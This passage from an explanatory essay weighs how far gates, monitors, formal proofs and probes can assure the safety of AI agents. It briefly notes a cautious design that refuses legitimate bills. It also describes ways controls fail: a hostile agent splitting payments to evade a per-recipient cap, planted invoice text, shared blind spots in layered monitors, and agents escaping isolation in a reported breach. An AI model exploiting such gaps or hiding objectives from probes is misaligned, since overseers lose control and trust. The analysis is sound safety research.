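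### Outputs that come with a proof

Some outputs do include evidence that they are correct. If a model claims that 8,633 is not a prime number and gives the factors 89 and 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm the claim by multiplying them. This check works even if the model found the factors by luck.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to claims that a calculator can't check. In a language such as Lean, the model writes a formal statement and a proof made of small logical steps, and a short program called the kernel checks that each step follows. Finding a proof may take days, but checking one is usually much faster. Because the kernel is short, people can study it thoroughly, which is what Anderson wanted for reference monitors.

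Necula applied the idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so its owner doesn't have to trust the supplier, which could equally be a language model.

Suppose the user wants a program that sorts her invoices by date, and the assistant supplies one with a proof that the output is always in date order. A program that discards every invoice and returns an empty list would also meet this specification, so it must also require the output to contain exactly the same invoices as the input. A proof of both conditions covers every possible list of invoices, which no amount of testing could do.

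For this task, the model's output does include some evidence that it is correct. The risk moves to the specification, where a user who can't read formal logic may not notice a missing condition. That could still be an improvement, because a short specification is easier to review than a long program. Manheim and Homewood point out that even developers often don't understand the effects of a change to a complex program, so watching an AI make such changes in real time isn't meaningful supervision.

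Proofs help little in the gutter example. The assistant could prove that the lines on the invoice add up to $400, but it can't prove anything about a phone call that no system recorded.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose extending this kind of proof to an AI system's effects on the world. Their framework has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
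- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

For the assistant, the specification might be that it never pays more than the agreed price. The world model would have to cover bank accounts, invoices and agreements, including spoken ones. The verifier would have to show that the assistant meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or does so with a high enough probability.

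One objection is that the proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of an overpayment is at most 0.01 per cent a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the world model omits something important, such as phone agreements. The overall upper limit on the chance of an overpayment is then about 5 per cent, and a better verifier would hardly lower it. Manheim and Homewood mention this line of work as a possible future alternative to limits that engineers devise for each application. They also warn that designing controls becomes impossible if the context changes or nobody limits what the system may do.

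Seth and Sankarapu note that aviation and medical devices can rely on safety cases partly because engineers understand how these products fail, and because physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which they operate. Advanced AI systems don't yet have comparable limits. A world model of an infusion pump therefore looks much more achievable than one of a general assistant's surroundings.

The AI system itself is also difficult to verify. Tuan and Sanyal note that model checking assumes precise rules for how a system moves from one state to the next, and that language-model agents lack such rules. CaMeLoT suggests verifying the program that the model writes and leaving the model itself unverified.

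Supporters can also reply that an incomplete world model can still be safe if it errs on the side of caution. CaMeLoT, for example, assumes that a loop could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans but won't overlook a violation inside the loop. A cautious model of the user's finances might assume that any invoice without a written quote could be wrong. The assistant would then never overpay for gutters, but it would refuse to pay many legitimate bills.

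### A gate can give full assurance about a narrow property

Added controls can guarantee some limits, so the argument goes too far if "partial" means that they guarantee nothing. If every payment passes through the gate and the running total is correct, the assistant can't exceed the daily cap, as proofs about such gates establish. This holds even if the model secretly plans to ruin the user, because the gate doesn't depend on the model's reasons.

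The guarantee covers only the rule as written. The cap applies to each recipient separately, so a hostile agent could pay a hundred accounts $1,000 each in a day. A second rule limiting total spending would prevent this.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mainly from Microsoft, states similar conditions for built-in designs such as FIDES. The guarantee against planted instructions holds when someone has labelled the data appropriately and specified the policies correctly. Added and built-in controls therefore share a weak point, since a missing label can defeat FIDES as well as Tether.

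Seth and Sankarapu accept that whether a control limits the harm a model does is a separate question from whether the model has a hidden objective. A control can limit harm whatever the model is like, as long as the control holds, but evidence that the model has no hidden objective has to come from somewhere else.

### Evidence about hidden objectives

Seth and Sankarapu propose examining the model's internal computations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally to predict something about its answer, such as whether the answer is deceptive. They cite experiments in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

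Those are good results, but a company would still have to investigate many false alarms. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in 11 would be correct. The probes also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from a vendor usually doesn't have.

Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that probes could replace one fragile assurance with another, since a probe might respond to something that merely accompanies deception. As well as using probes, they suggest disabling parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after safety training. If the results still can't be reproduced reliably, they say, governments should demand narrower safety claims. Probes give outsiders some access to a model's reasons, but they are far from proving that a hidden objective is absent.

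### Tasks without a checkable answer

Agents can't produce verifiable outputs for much of what people want them to do. No one can prove that an email to a grieving client strikes the right tone, or that one roofer will do a better job than another. Much human work doesn't come with proof either. An accountant's clients, for example, rely on her training, her record and the possibility of suing her.

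Many tasks can be partly checked, so it matters which rules a company writes. A company could require the assistant to compare every invoice with a written quote and to ask the user when there isn't one. For the gutter overcharge, the assistant would then ask, "The invoice is for $400 and I have no quote. Should I pay it?" The user remembers the phone call and says no. The rule works here because it leaves the decision to the only person who knows the missing fact.

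### Partial controls compared with constant approval

Asking users to approve commands works only if they aren't asked too often. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that people who approve commands all day catch very few dangerous ones. A control with known gaps may therefore be better than the prompts it replaces.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers have undervalued secure designs because the usual comparison is with an unprotected agent that acts freely. Against that baseline, secure designs can reduce the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents complete by up to 30 per cent. In practice, companies often make unprotected agents ask a person before doing anything important, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when it can't establish that an action complies with the policy.

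In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut user approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the task completion rate. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it, so the user answers one question instead of ten for an email that lists ten jobs.

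The test counted the approvals the agents would have needed and assumed that people would grant them. It didn't measure whether people judge one request more carefully than ten. Vouching for a whole email is also risky, because a user who skims the ten jobs may vouch for an eleventh that an attacker added at the end.

### Whether more layers help

Companies often respond to doubts about a single control by adding others. If a gate and a monitor each miss 10 per cent of violations and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. If they miss the same violations, 10 per cent get past both, the same as with one control.

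Real cases usually fall in between. Suppose both controls always miss 4 per cent of violations, perhaps because neither can read scanned documents, and each independently misses 6.25 per cent of the rest. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, and together they miss about 4.4 per cent. A third control with the same blind spot would reduce this only to 4.02 per cent, and adding more such controls could never reduce it below 4 per cent.

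Anthropic's experiment gives a rough measure of such overlap. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. They blocked six, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same component. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's package service gave the agents a way around both their isolation from each other and the network restrictions. Foerster and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that use a screen. One safeguard compares a screenshot of a web page with the page's code, and another asks a second model to confirm what the first model reported. An attacker who controls part of the page can influence the evidence that both safeguards use.

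Layers of oversight are more useful when they fail for different reasons. A sentence in an invoice that misleads one language model may well mislead another, but it can't change a running total of payments. Adding a daily spending cap to a language-model judge therefore probably helps more than adding a second judge, at least for limiting financial loss.

### Which premises survive

The answer depends on the property that the company wants to be sure of.

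| Property | Best available support | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stays within the daily cap | A proof about the gate | Payments that bypass the gate, or incorrect totals |
| Text in an invoice can't add steps to the plan | The design of an agent like CaMeL | Text that becomes an instruction to another agent |
| A program meets its specification | A machine-checked proof | A specification that omits something the user wants |
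| An email contains no personal data | A measured miss rate | New kinds of content, or deliberate attacks |
| The invoice is for the right amount | A comparison with a written quote | An agreement that nobody recorded |
| The model has no hidden objective | Tests and probes | An objective that neither detects |

The premise that controls lack access to an agent's reasons is largely true of gates, but less true of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The premise is decisive only for the property in the last row of the table, because the other properties concern what the agent does or produces.

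The premise is that an output contains nothing to show it is correct. This is true for most everyday work, including payments and emails, but not for mathematics or software with a formal specification.

The limit on what rules and judges can decide applies to every row, including those with built-in checks. CaMeL needs policies, a proof needs a specification, and guaranteed safe AI needs both a specification and a world model. The argument is therefore right that a permitted action may still be wrong, but it would be a mistake to attribute this to adding the controls afterwards. An agent built on CaMeL from the start could also have paid $400 for the gutters. Building the check in does protect better against planted instructions, but it leaves the agent unable to do some tasks.
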